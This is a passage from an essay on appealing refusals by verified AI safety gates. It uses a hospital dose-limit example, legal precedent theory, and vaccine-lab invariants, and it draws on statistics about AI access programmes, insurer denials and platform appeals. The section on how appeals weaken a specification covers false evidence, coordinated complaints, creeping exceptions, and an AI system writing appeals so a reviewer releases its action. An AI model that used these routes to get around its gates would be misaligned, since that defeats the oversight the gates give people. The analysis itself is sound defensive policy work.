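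Of the two remaining exceptions for monitored patients, the one limited to the confirmed dose is strictly less permissive, because the other allows everything it allows and more. But the committee might have a good reason to choose the higher limit, since pain often gets worse in hospital and the stricter clause would require another appeal before a doctor could raise the dose even slightly. However, 150 mg is only 18 mg below the amount that the world model treats as harmful, while 120 mg is 48 mg below it, and the world model could be wrong. The verifier can prove that both clauses keep the invariant, but people have to decide how much pain relief justifies a smaller margin.

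*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* likewise treats correctness as only part of a good repair. The repaired requirement must hold for all the recorded behaviour that the engineers supply, and the tool then optimizes it for practical qualities collectively called "desirability". For a dose limit, one such quality might be that a nurse can explain the clause to a patient.

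Counting the newly permitted totals can also mislead when neither amendment includes the other. If the committee overruled the weekend decision, it could consider allowing all tolerant patients their confirmed dose, monitored or not. This would permit 90 new totals, while the clause allowing 1.25 times the dose would permit 120. But 30 of the 90 are for unmonitored patients, so the amendment that permits fewer totals might well be riskier. If the committee has reasonable estimates of the danger, it should weight the totals by them.

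### Earlier decisions as precedents

Requiring an amendment to respect earlier decisions resembles how common-law courts follow precedent. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Grant Lamond argues that a precedent records a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct, rather than creating a rule. The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal theory, the reason model. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) explains the theory and tests it against a common practice of judges.

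In the reason model, a case consists of factors that favour one side or the other, an outcome, and the reason the court gave for it. The decision establishes that this reason outweighs any opposing reason present in the case. A later court may decide freely as long as it does not contradict the priorities established by earlier cases.

Mullins gives the example of an airline that refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The court held that this was not discrimination, because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk, even though the passenger had it on a leash or in a cage. The risk therefore outweighs the leash or cage. Another passenger then wants to bring a dog that is also a risk and on a leash. The court can't use the leash as its reason to rule for this passenger, but if the dog is an assistance animal, it can rule on that ground, because the crocodile wasn't one.

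The same reasoning works for the two refusals that the hospital's reviewers upheld. In both, the reason was that the order exceeded 90 mg. The man going home for the weekend had tolerance but no monitoring, so the limit outweighs tolerance. The patient new to the drug had monitoring but no tolerance, so the limit also outweighs monitoring. A pharmacist who wants to release 120 mg therefore can't rely on either one alone, but can rely on both together, because neither of the earlier patients had both. That decision would establish that the two together outweigh the limit, which is close to what the committee's last two candidates allow.

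Horty showed that his model is equivalent to a more traditional account of precedent, in which a later court may add an exception to an earlier rule as long as the narrowed rule gives the same result in the cases already decided under the original rule. An amended dose limit must pass a similar test and also preserve the invariants.

The reason model leaves reviewers much discretion. Suppose the next monitored, tolerant patient has failing kidneys. Kidney failure wasn't a factor in the earlier cases, so a reviewer may either refuse the drug because of it or follow the precedent and release the drug. Reviewers also choose how to word their reasons, and reasons that list more factors bind later reviewers less. If the pharmacist releases the 120 mg because of "tolerance, monitoring and severe pain", the ruling doesn't cover a patient with moderate pain. In the basic version of the model, a factor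 is either present or absent, so the committee can't use the precedents to decide whether to stop at 120 mg or 150 mg.

Mullins considers another freedom, which judges sometimes use to avoid a precedent by claiming that its outcome depended on a fact the earlier court didn't list among its reasons. A later reviewer could similarly claim that the patient won only because they were under 60. Mullins proves that if courts can always do this, the reasons they gave have no effect, and a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong on every factor. He defends the reason model by treating this practice as a restricted form of overruling, which needs its own justification. A hospital could adopt that idea by requiring reviewers to say when they are narrowing an earlier decision and to refer it to the committee.

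Such precedents would guide the people who hear appeals and draft amendments. The gate would still apply only the text of the specification, so until somebody intervened, it would refuse a patient who was covered by a precedent but not by the text.

### Releasing the amendment and reopening old refusals

After choosing an amendment, the hospital has to prove the final text again, because a late wording change can alter what a clause allows and other proofs may depend on the old limit. Suppose the ward can dispense at most 500 mg of drug X a day and has five patients who take it. Under the old limit, those patients could receive no more than 450 mg in total, so the hospital could prove that the ward limit would never block anyone's dose. If one of them can now have 150 mg, the total could reach 510 mg, and the proof fails. The committee might have to raise the ward limit too, or the new clause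 could cause the system to refuse another patient's ordinary dose.

The next stage is to run the new specification alongside the old one. The gate continues to enforce the old limit but records what it would have done under the new one, and a pharmacist looks at every order on which they disagree. A similar list has proved useful for access control. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) presents a tool, ACtests, that reports which denied requests a change would allow and which allowed requests it would deny. ACtests found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of 193 public web application configurations. The maintainers have confirmed 54 of them and fixed 44. If the pharmacist's list includes patients the committee didn't have in mind, the committee should look for a narrower clause.

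The hospital can then enforce the amendment on one ward, with a quick way to return to the old specification. This should reveal practical problems, such as pharmacists forgetting to renew confirmations of tolerance, but not rare harms. Fifty orders without an accident would show only that the risk of an accident is probably below 6% per order. For rare harms, the hospital has to rely mostly on the proof and the quality of the world model.

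If the amendment corrects a mistake, the same mistake has probably affected other people. The hospital should search its log for refusals based partly on the 90 mg limit, including those that nobody appealed, and recheck those requests under the amended rule. If it finds 40, perhaps 12 would now pass and 18 would still fail. For the other 10, somebody would have to ring the patients or their doctors, because nobody had recorded whether the patient was tolerant.

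In each old case, the hospital should judge the refusal by the patient's condition at the time, but it needs a current confirmation of tolerance to decide whether the patient should have the drug now. Patients who still need the drug should come first. The others may be owed an explanation and an apology, and compensation if the refusal harmed them.

### A public register

Other people can use a ruling only if they know about it. Abiri proposes "a public register of appeals, outcomes, and resulting rule amendments" for consequential decisions by AI systems. He mentions the register only briefly, as part of a larger plan in which institutions would also publish their rules in plain language, log every change and regularly review recurring problems. If the committee in the pharmacy case chose the stricter of the two clauses for monitored patients, an entry could look like this.

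> The safety software refused an order for 120 mg of Drug X because it exceeded the daily limit of 90 mg. A pharmacist released the dose because the patient's tolerance had been confirmed and nurses were monitoring them. The medicines committee has changed the limit so that monitored patients can have a dose that a pharmacist has confirmed they tolerate. It considered allowing 1.25 times that dose but wanted a larger safety margin. Two earlier refusals still stand because one patient had no tolerance and the other had no monitoring. The hospital is checking 40 other refusals made under the old limit.

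A patient who is refused under the new clause could use this entry to argue that their case is similar, or that the committee's safety margin is too large. Reviewers would have the reasons for earlier decisions in one place, as the reason model requires. The register should also include successful appeals that led to no amendment. If eight patients have won appeals against the same limit and the committee has kept it each time, a patients' group should be able to see that and ask why.

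Publishing appeals can reveal sensitive information. Even without a name, an unusual illness and a date may be enough to identify a patient, so a small hospital might have to delay entries or combine several cases. A bank couldn't publish the details of an appeal that revealed how to get around its fraud checks, though it could publish the outcome and whether the bank changed the rule.

Abiri's case for the register is about legitimacy. He thinks people are more likely to accept an AI system's authority if they can see its rules and challenge them, and he warns that if people see no way for appeals to change policy, they will learn that the process is for show. That is a good reason to publish what happens after an appeal, but it doesn't show that the amendments are right, because a committee could earn a good reputation by granting popular exceptions that make the drug less safe.

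## Limits on what an appeal may change

If a medicines committee raises a dose limit too far, it may harm patients one at a time, and the hospital can lower the limit again. Other constraints guard against mistakes that nobody could reverse. Suppose an AI agent runs the equipment in a vaccine laboratory, and its specification forbids growing any virus on a list of the most dangerous ones. A researcher needs one of these viruses for a live vaccine and appeals the gate's refusal. The researcher may well be right, but someone who wants a weapon could give the reviewers the same reason.

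### The argument for a fixed limit

Attackers can appeal more than once. If reviewers catch 99% of dishonest appeals and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 dishonest appeals succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One success might be enough to start an epidemic. If a gate allows no appeals, repeating a request doesn't change the result.

Dishonest appeals can also be hard to recognise. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's post about one of its Claude models, warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This is partly because legitimate research involves similar work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, involved isolating toxic components of snake venom.

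Honest appeals can weaken a limit too. The reviewer meets a frustrated researcher with a good cause, but never the people who would die in an outbreak, and each exception makes a slightly wider one easier to defend. An AI system could also write the appeal for its user. A gate is attractive mainly because people don't have to trust the AI system, and they lose some of that benefit if its arguments persuade a reviewer to allow the action.

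The best reply is that a fixed limit can also kill people if it is wrong. If one of the listed viruses starts to spread, a ban on growing it could delay a vaccine. Researchers who can't appeal may do the work by hand, without a gate. A fixed limit is also open to manipulation, because somebody has to write the list, and a person who influences the drafting could do more damage than one who wins an appeal. These points suggest that the argument for a fixed limit is mainly a reason to restrict who can release a dangerous action and how quickly. It gives much less reason to stop people from disputing the limit.

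### The argument for contestation

In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt contrasts rules written in ordinary language with rules written in code. Somebody has to interpret a written law in each new case, so the people it binds can argue about what it means. Code fixes the interpretation in advance, even for situations its writers did not foresee.

Laurence Diver's book *Digisprudence* treats code as an extreme form of legalism, in which people must follow rules without any chance to question them. A program can enforce a rule the moment it applies, without the delay a statute leaves between making a rule and enforcing it. Diver thinks designers should build code from the start with some of the features that make law legitimate, including ways to contest a rule and some delay before it takes effect.

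This argument is particularly strong for a gate. Someone who thinks a law doesn't apply to them can often act anyway and defend themselves in court, and courts discover many bad rules this way. The researcher can't grow the virus first and argue later, so without appeals, the people who maintain the list might never hear about the vaccine.

Defenders of a fixed limit can reply that societies already make some actions nearly impossible without waiting for a court case, for example by locking up nuclear material. The people whom an outbreak would kill also have a claim to protection, and nobody asks them before granting an exception. A rule could be legitimate because of how a society adopted it, even if it allows no exceptions in individual cases.

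If both arguments are right about their main point, a laboratory can refuse to release the virus even on appeal and still let the researcher dispute the list, with somebody obliged to answer. It remains in dispute whether it is acceptable to refuse a researcher today who is right. That depends on how much harm a wrong exception could do, so the answer should differ between a virus and a painkiller.

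### Choosing the protected invariants

One compromise is to let appeals change most of a specification but not its protected invariants. A property deserves this protection if breaking it could cause severe, irreversible harm, especially to people who had no say. The case for protecting it is weaker if staff would notice a mistake early and could correct it.

An invariant should describe the harm as directly as the verifier can check. "The agent never grows a listed virus" would permanently rule out making a vaccine that requires growing one. "No listed virus leaves the sealed laboratory alive" protects the public from the same danger and leaves room for an exception. This second invariant is harder to prove because the verifier needs a good model of air filters, waste and staff movements. If that model is poor, the first invariant may be safer until someone improves the model.

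Dalrymple and colleagues describe a societal risk curve, which sets how often a society will accept accidents of a given size. It might allow an accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years, but one that kills ten thousand only once in ten million years. The limits on severe accidents would be a natural source of invariants, while committees could adjust rules that affect only mild ones.

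The operator shouldn't choose the invariants alone. A hospital that is tired of appeals could call the 90 mg limit an invariant, and a company could protect a rule that mainly suits its business. Having too many invariants would also bring back the problem of a fixed limit. A reasonable test is to ask the operator to describe the catastrophe each invariant prevents.

### Evidence for dangerous permissions

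Another compromise is to allow every kind of appeal but demand stronger evidence for more dangerous permissions. Let *B* be the benefit of granting an honest request, *H* the harm of granting a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that the request is dangerous. Granting it does more good than harm on average if (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, which means that

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If an overdose is 50 times as bad as a night of untreated pain, the pharmacist can release the drug when the chance of an overdose is below about 2%. Old prescriptions and a phone call might be enough to show that the chance is that low. If misuse of the virus would do a million times as much harm as the vaccine would do good, the chance of misuse has to be below one in a million.

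Even very good checks may not achieve this. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the checks reject 99% of malicious applicants and approve 90% of honest ones. About one in 90,000 approved applicants would then be malicious, which is eleven times the acceptable rate. At this level of danger, a higher standard of evidence amounts to a ban, and telling researchers so would be more honest than holding hearings that none of them can win.

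Reducing *H* is often the better option. The researcher could work with a weakened strain, or in a facility where two other people must approve each step. An appeal could then be about what conditions make the work safe, and the applicant's character would matter less.

### When the refusal has to stand

Invariants can also be wrong, so somebody must be able to change them. The reviewer of a single appeal shouldn't have this power, but a regulator or legislature could, through a public procedure with published reasons, independent experts and a waiting period before the change takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer collective deliberation about risk, which supports this approach, although they don't propose a procedure for appeals. The reviewer who refuses the vaccine researcher should have to send the case to the regulator or legislature, because otherwise the procedure would mainly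 serve people who can afford a campaign.

A public procedure may take months, which is a serious problem during an epidemic. The law could allow emergency permissions that expire after a few weeks and apply only to named laboratories. Some evidence would also have to stay secret, because a public hearing about how a virus could escape might help someone trying to make that happen.

Meanwhile, the researcher may be able to reach the goal another way. When Anthropic's biology safeguards block a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. This helps little if someone needs the stronger model, but it is better than no answer. Similarly, a laboratory's gate could refer the work to a licensed facility, and a hospital could offer a different painkiller.

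If no other remedy is available, there is a good case for compensation. Governments that take land for a road usually pay the owner, because the public benefits while one person bears the loss. Similarly, a refusal may protect everybody from a small risk of catastrophe at the expense of the person refused. The payments would also show which clauses are expensive, which could prompt a review. But money can't replace a vaccine for the people who needed it, and an operator might find it cheaper to keep paying than to fix a bad rule.

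### How appeals can weaken a specification

False evidence is the simplest threat. Reviewers can respond by checking where a document came from. For example, a pharmacist can ring the clinic that supposedly wrote a prescription, using a number from a public directory rather than the one on the prescription. Such checks show that a document is genuine, but a scientist with genuine credentials can still have bad intentions.

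Coordinated complaints can make a rule look worse than it is. If 200 people report that the gate wrongly refused them, the committee may assume that the rule often fails, even if most of the stories are copies. The committee should investigate a random sample of the complaints and count confirmed false refusals rather than complaints. It should not dismiss complaints just because they are coordinated, since a patients' group with 200 genuine cases would also organise.

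Small exceptions are harder to guard against, because each may be reasonable. Suppose the hospital first lets monitored patients have a dose they are known to tolerate. After another appeal, it raises the limit to 1.25 times that dose. Later it agrees that a patient who wears a wristband sensor counts as monitored. A patient at home who tolerates 120 mg can now have 150 mg, although in the invented world model above, 132 mg or more could harm someone without a nurse nearby. The verifier still finds a proof, because the record lists the patient as "monitored" and the invariant's formula hasn't changed, even though the meaning of "monitored" has.

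A cumulative review would compare the current specification with both the original and last month's version, and would cover the definitions of the facts. It should also check how much safety margin is left. If an invariant caps total risk, the verifier will block an exception that would exceed the cap, but earlier exceptions may already have used up the margin that covered errors in the world model.

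Delay helps with all these threats because it gives reviewers time to check documents and notice that similar complaints have arrived together. Diver values delay because it gives people time to question a rule before it binds them, but here it also protects the rule from its challengers. Delay also makes honest applicants wait, so it makes more sense for amendments than for a single urgent dose.

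### Access programmes for blocked researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes that let some people past safeguards against serious misuse. These safeguards are not formally verified. Anthropic's biology safeguards, for example, are classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous requests, and they sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. The programmes are still useful evidence about how an institution decides who may do dangerous but legitimate work.

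Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals and organisations. Red Team Access, for organisations only, covers penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

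More dangerous access requires more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also provide evidence of its expertise, such as an accreditation, and attest to background checks and other security controls. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer.

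Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain prohibited in every tier. No application can unlock them, just as none can unlock a protected invariant, but there is no proof that the safeguards always stop these activities.

The security researcher whose chatbot declined to write an exploit for a client's server would probably need Red Team Access. Someone working alone can't apply for it, and work for clients needs separate approval. A firm may qualify if it has recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without that or similar proof, the requirements for a small firm include at least two certified testers, so a one-person business would not qualify even if the client's permission is genuine.

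Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. An older page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, acknowledged that the company would sometimes wrongly decline eligible applicants, and offered a report or appeal form. The current page mentions no appeal, although the form may still exist. Reapplying helps an applicant who forgot a certificate. It helps less if the applicant thinks Anthropic misjudged the evidence it already had, or objects to the criteria themselves. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an organisation's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, neither of which better paperwork will change.

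OpenAI has one programme for security work (*Trusted Access for Cyber*) and two for biology (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and *Life Science Research Special Access Program*). The security form is for enterprises, but individuals can verify their identity separately. Higher tiers require further proof that the applicant is a legitimate defender, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

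| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What approval gives | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier | Identity, work and security controls, plus expertise or authorisation for higher tiers | Fewer blocks on security work, depending on the tier | New application after seven days |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Enterprises on this form | Government ID, business information and planned use | Capable models for authorised defensive work | No appeal mentioned |
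| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and research purpose | OpenAI's main models for approved biology research | No appeal mentioned |
| OpenAI, special access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Governance, biosafety, security and intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use topics, but none on weapons | No appeal mentioned |

Under OpenAI's terms for the cybersecurity and biology research programmes, giving false information is a material breach, and the company may suspend access at its sole discretion. OpenAI can therefore stop a dishonest user quickly, but a user suspended by mistake has no stated way to object.

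All these programmes exempt a class of people and leave the rule unchanged for everyone else. SecurityBrief reports OpenAI's view that access to security tools should depend partly on who uses them. This makes sense when the same request is harmless from one person and dangerous from another. It doesn't help a student whose harmless question sets off a classifier, because the student has no reason to join a programme for professionals.

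Anthropic's August 2026 change to its biology safeguards did correct the rule. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would stop many legitimate ones. It then rewrote the classifier's written rules to allow more benign uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People asking about their lab results benefited without having to apply.

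The new rules still blocked professional work such as virology and drug development. Anthropic now has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for such work, through which researchers can apply for advanced capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A gate could combine the two approaches by making a laboratory's licence one of the facts in the specification, much as the hospital records a patient's tolerance. The verifier could then prove that only licensed laboratories grow the virus, but the licence issuer would still have to judge which laboratories to trust.

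## Measuring whether appeals find the errors

A hospital can't tell from appeal statistics alone how often its pharmacy gate is wrong to refuse, because people choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have much better or worse cases than those who don't. Suppose patients and doctors appeal 3% of refusals and reviewers reverse 80% of those. The low appeal rate doesn't show that refusals are nearly always right, nor does the high reversal rate show that most are wrong.

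### Shavell's model

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives an economic reason for having appeals. People who lose a case know things about it that the legal system doesn't. If they appeal mainly when the decision was wrong, the higher court reconsiders only a small group of cases, many of which were decided wrongly. This may cost less than making every trial more accurate.

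In a simple version of the argument, people appeal if their expected gain is larger than the cost, which includes time and effort. Let *G* be the gain from winning, *c* the cost of appealing, *w* the chance of a reversal for someone wrongly refused, and *r* the chance for someone rightly refused. Only the wrongly refused appeal if

*rG* < *c* < *wG*.

If winning an appeal is worth €100, and reviewers would reverse 10% of correct refusals and 80% of false ones, an appeal has to cost between €10 and €80 to attract only users who were wrongly refused. At €5 everybody appeals, and at €90 nobody does, even though reviewers would reverse most of the false refusals.

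Even if every appeal comes from someone who was wrongly refused, the reversal rate doesn't measure how often the gate is wrong. Reviewers would reverse 80% of appeals whether the gate had made ten false refusals or ten thousand.

Shavell assumes that judges look only at what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, and Shavell (1996) defended it in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. If only patients with good cases appealed, for example, a pharmacist could save time by granting every appeal unread. But once patients noticed, those who had been rightly refused would appeal too, and an appeal would no longer be evidence that the refusal was wrong. The pharmacist therefore has to judge each case on the medical evidence.

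Appeals can also be rare because the original decisions are good. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that decision makers who expect an appeal will often make better decisions to avoid one, so an appeals process can improve decisions even if people rarely use it. This effect can apply to the committee that sets the dose limit, but not to the verifier, which can't anticipate an appeal.

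The model can fail for several reasons. Nobody appeals a refusal they don't know about, however low the cost. Illness and poverty raise the cost unevenly, so an hour on the phone that is a nuisance to one patient may be impossible for another. The gain also varies. A rightly refused patient with €1,000 to gain will appeal at a cost of €60, because a 10% chance of winning is worth €100. People also act on the chance they think they have, and a patient who reads that software has "proved" the dose unacceptable may think they have none. Software that writes the appeal can push the cost below €10, so that everybody appeals.

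### One set of statistics, three error rates

In an invented example, a hospital's gate refuses 2,000 orders in a year, and 200 of the refusals are false. Patients appeal 30% of the false refusals (60 appeals) and 5% of the 1,800 correct ones (90 appeals). Reviewers reverse 80% of the false refusals they see (48) and 10% of the correct ones (9), so they reverse 57 of the 150 appealed refusals, or 38%.

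Yet 152 false refusals remain. The appeals corrected only 24% of the errors, because 30% of wrongly refused patients appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded. Perfect reviewers would raise the correction rate to 30%, while doubling the share of wrongly refused patients who appeal would raise it to 48%. The hospital should therefore probably improve its refusal notices before it retrains its pharmacists.

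The hospital knows there were 2,000 refusals, 150 appeals and 57 reversals, but it doesn't know which refusals are false. Other hospitals could have the same counts and very different error rates, even if their reviewers were equally accurate.

| False refusals | Wrongly refused who appeal | Rightly refused who appeal | Appeals | Reversals | False refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 4.6% | 150 | 57 | 12 |
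| 200 | 30% | 5% | 150 | 57 | 152 |
| 400 | 15% | 5.6% | 150 | 57 | 352 |

### Appeals against insurers

The same problem affects some of the best available statistics. Many American health insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. The refusal comes before the action, as it does at a gate. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that many older Americans have instead of the government's own Medicare insurance.

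In 2024, these insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

About 9% of all denials were overturned on appeal. If the reviewers were always right, at least 9% of denials were wrong, and at most about 98%, since the only denials known to be right are the 2% that insurers upheld on appeal. Even the 9% is uncertain because, as KFF points out, some requests may have lacked the required documents, so the insurer could have been right to deny them at first. A gate that refuses a dose because nobody recorded the patient's tolerance would create the same ambiguity, so the hospital should count appeals won on new evidence separately.

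According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. But insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so there is no new figure for the share of denials appealed. The fall in the overturn rate from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real trend, because the 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

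Reversal rates also depend on whether anyone checks the reviewer's decisions. In 2025, insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The rate is higher in Medicare Advantage, where an independent body automatically reviews every denial that the insurer upholds. The government's health inspectorate has suggested that this makes insurers examine the first appeal more carefully. If so, the higher rate partly reflects better reviews.

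Results can be quite different at later stages of appeal. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* examined independent second reviews of refusals to cover GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, and found persistently low success rates. Most disputes end before that stage, so the cases that reach it are not typical. The records also contained too little clinical information to judge whether the decisions were right.

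### Appeals against platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, people in the EU can complain to the platform and then go to an outside dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* gives a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, calculated from 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes. Depending on how many of those succeeded, the overall rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

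Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) illustrates a different problem, which is that users can win appeals without anyone checking for an error. This dispute body, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. After seeing the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193, so platforms lost 59% of the cases it could review. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't send the content and the user won by default. Including these defaults would raise the platforms' losses to 88%, but wouldn't identify any more mistakes.

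Defaults were especially common in disputes over suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible ones but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. If an operator lost its gate's logs, reviewers would also lack the evidence to judge its refusals, and its reversal rate would mostly reflect its record keeping.

Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a German dispute body where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of cases where it carried out a substantive legal review. TikTok handled the content in line with the outcome in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. Winning often made no practical difference, so a hospital should count how many patients received the drug after winning and how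 many got it in time to help.

People also appeal platforms' decisions to leave content up. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of these decisions, compared with 52% of decisions to remove content. A gate would receive few appeals against its approvals, so its appeal statistics would provide almost no evidence about dangerous approvals.

### Appeals against account bans

The table uses three Anthropic reports with figures on bans from its AI services: *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The percentages are approximate because an appeal may concern a ban from an earlier period.

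| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in six months, from 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The figures don't show whether the reversal rate rose because the company banned more people by mistake or because its reviewers became more generous. Many banned accounts may also belong to spammers who open another account instead of appealing, which would keep the share of appeals low even if the company banned many honest users.

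These numbers are a poor guide to the error rate of a gate that refuses single actions, because they cover bans based on an account's behaviour. They don't include single requests that a safeguard blocked. The headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests and child safety, not appeals against bans.

### Who fails to appeal

Appeal rates vary far more than errors alone could plausibly explain. In the 2024 insurance data, patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. In the government's own Medicare programme in 2022, they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of those appeals. This difference would arise if people appealed equipment denials only when they had strong cases, though the two services may also have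 different error rates. Kaiser doesn't fit the pattern, since it had the lowest appeal rate of the insurers and also the lowest reversal rate, 51.0%.

Appeal rates also vary by country. Appeals Centre Europe received more eligible disputes from Belgium than from Germany, which has about seven times as many people. This may be partly because Germans can also use User Rights, which is based in Berlin. The Centre had its busiest month in March 2026, when user groups were especially active, so organised help can evidently bring in cases that individuals would not have filed.

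None of these sources followed wrongly refused people to find out which of them did not appeal. A hospital could do this by reviewing a random sample of refused patients, identifying those who were wrongly refused, and comparing their appeal rates by age, language and illness. Comparing appeal rates among all refused patients would be less useful, since a group might appeal rarely because the gate makes few mistakes about it.

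### Appeals written with AI

Language models have made it much easier to write a complaint. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. The share filed by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. The study can't show that AI caused the rise, although the timing fits and the increase persisted after adjustments for district, case type and the pandemic.

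Cohen-Sasson looked for AI's influence by scoring complaints on three features of style, including how much sentence length varied. Among complaints written without a court form, those that looked AI-written had more legal citations but were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. This may mean that AI makes weak cases look better, or that people with weaker cases are more likely to use it.

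Easier filing seems to have brought in new plaintiffs, but not especially poor ones. About 79% of the plaintiffs with AI-like complaints were appearing for the first time in the sample, compared with 70% of the others. Over the same period, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

Complaint bodies report similar pressure. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes, used to receive about 30,000 cases a year. It received 45,000 in 2024–25 and expected up to 55,000 the next year, according to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that the Commission's president told lawyers AI was the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase. In a preliminary survey described in Clayton Utz's *Drowning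 in dismissal claims*, 40% of applicants said they had used AI, and a Commission official warned that it can make people too optimistic about winning.

The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 54% more complaints in 2025 but opened only 19% more inquiries, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). The office thinks one reason is that AI tools recommend it to people. Some of those people may have had good cases but not known where to take them. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* notes that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words.

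Both effects appear if the invented hospital gives every patient software that drafts an appeal. Suppose 60% of refused patients now appeal, whether or not the refusal was correct. That makes 120 appeals against false refusals and 1,080 against correct ones. If the reviewers are as accurate as before, they reverse 96 false refusals and 108 correct ones. The reversal rate falls from 38% to 17%, which could suggest a better gate or worse appeals, even though the hospital has corrected twice as many false refusals. It has also wrongly released twelve times as many orders and done eight times as many reviews. The reviewers would probably become less accurate under that load.

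A brief first check could reduce reviewers' workload. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) argues for a direct appeal when the initial chance of success is high, a screening stage when it is moderate, and no appeal when it is very low. For a pharmacy, a nurse could do the screening by checking whether the patient mentions a fact that the gate ignored. Ruling out appeals would be risky because the hospital would need a reliable estimate of their chance of success, and past appeals can't provide one for people who never appealed.

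### A random audit

A better estimate comes from refusals that the hospital picks at random, whether or not anyone appealed. Suppose it draws 200 of its 2,000 refusals, and clinicians gather the evidence and find that 20 were false. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.021.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points. The hospital can therefore estimate that between 6% and 14% of its refusals, or 120 to 280, were false. Someone using only the appeal statistics could have estimated 57 errors by counting reversals, or 760 by applying the 38% reversal rate to every refusal. A margin of 2 points would require auditing about 600 refusals.

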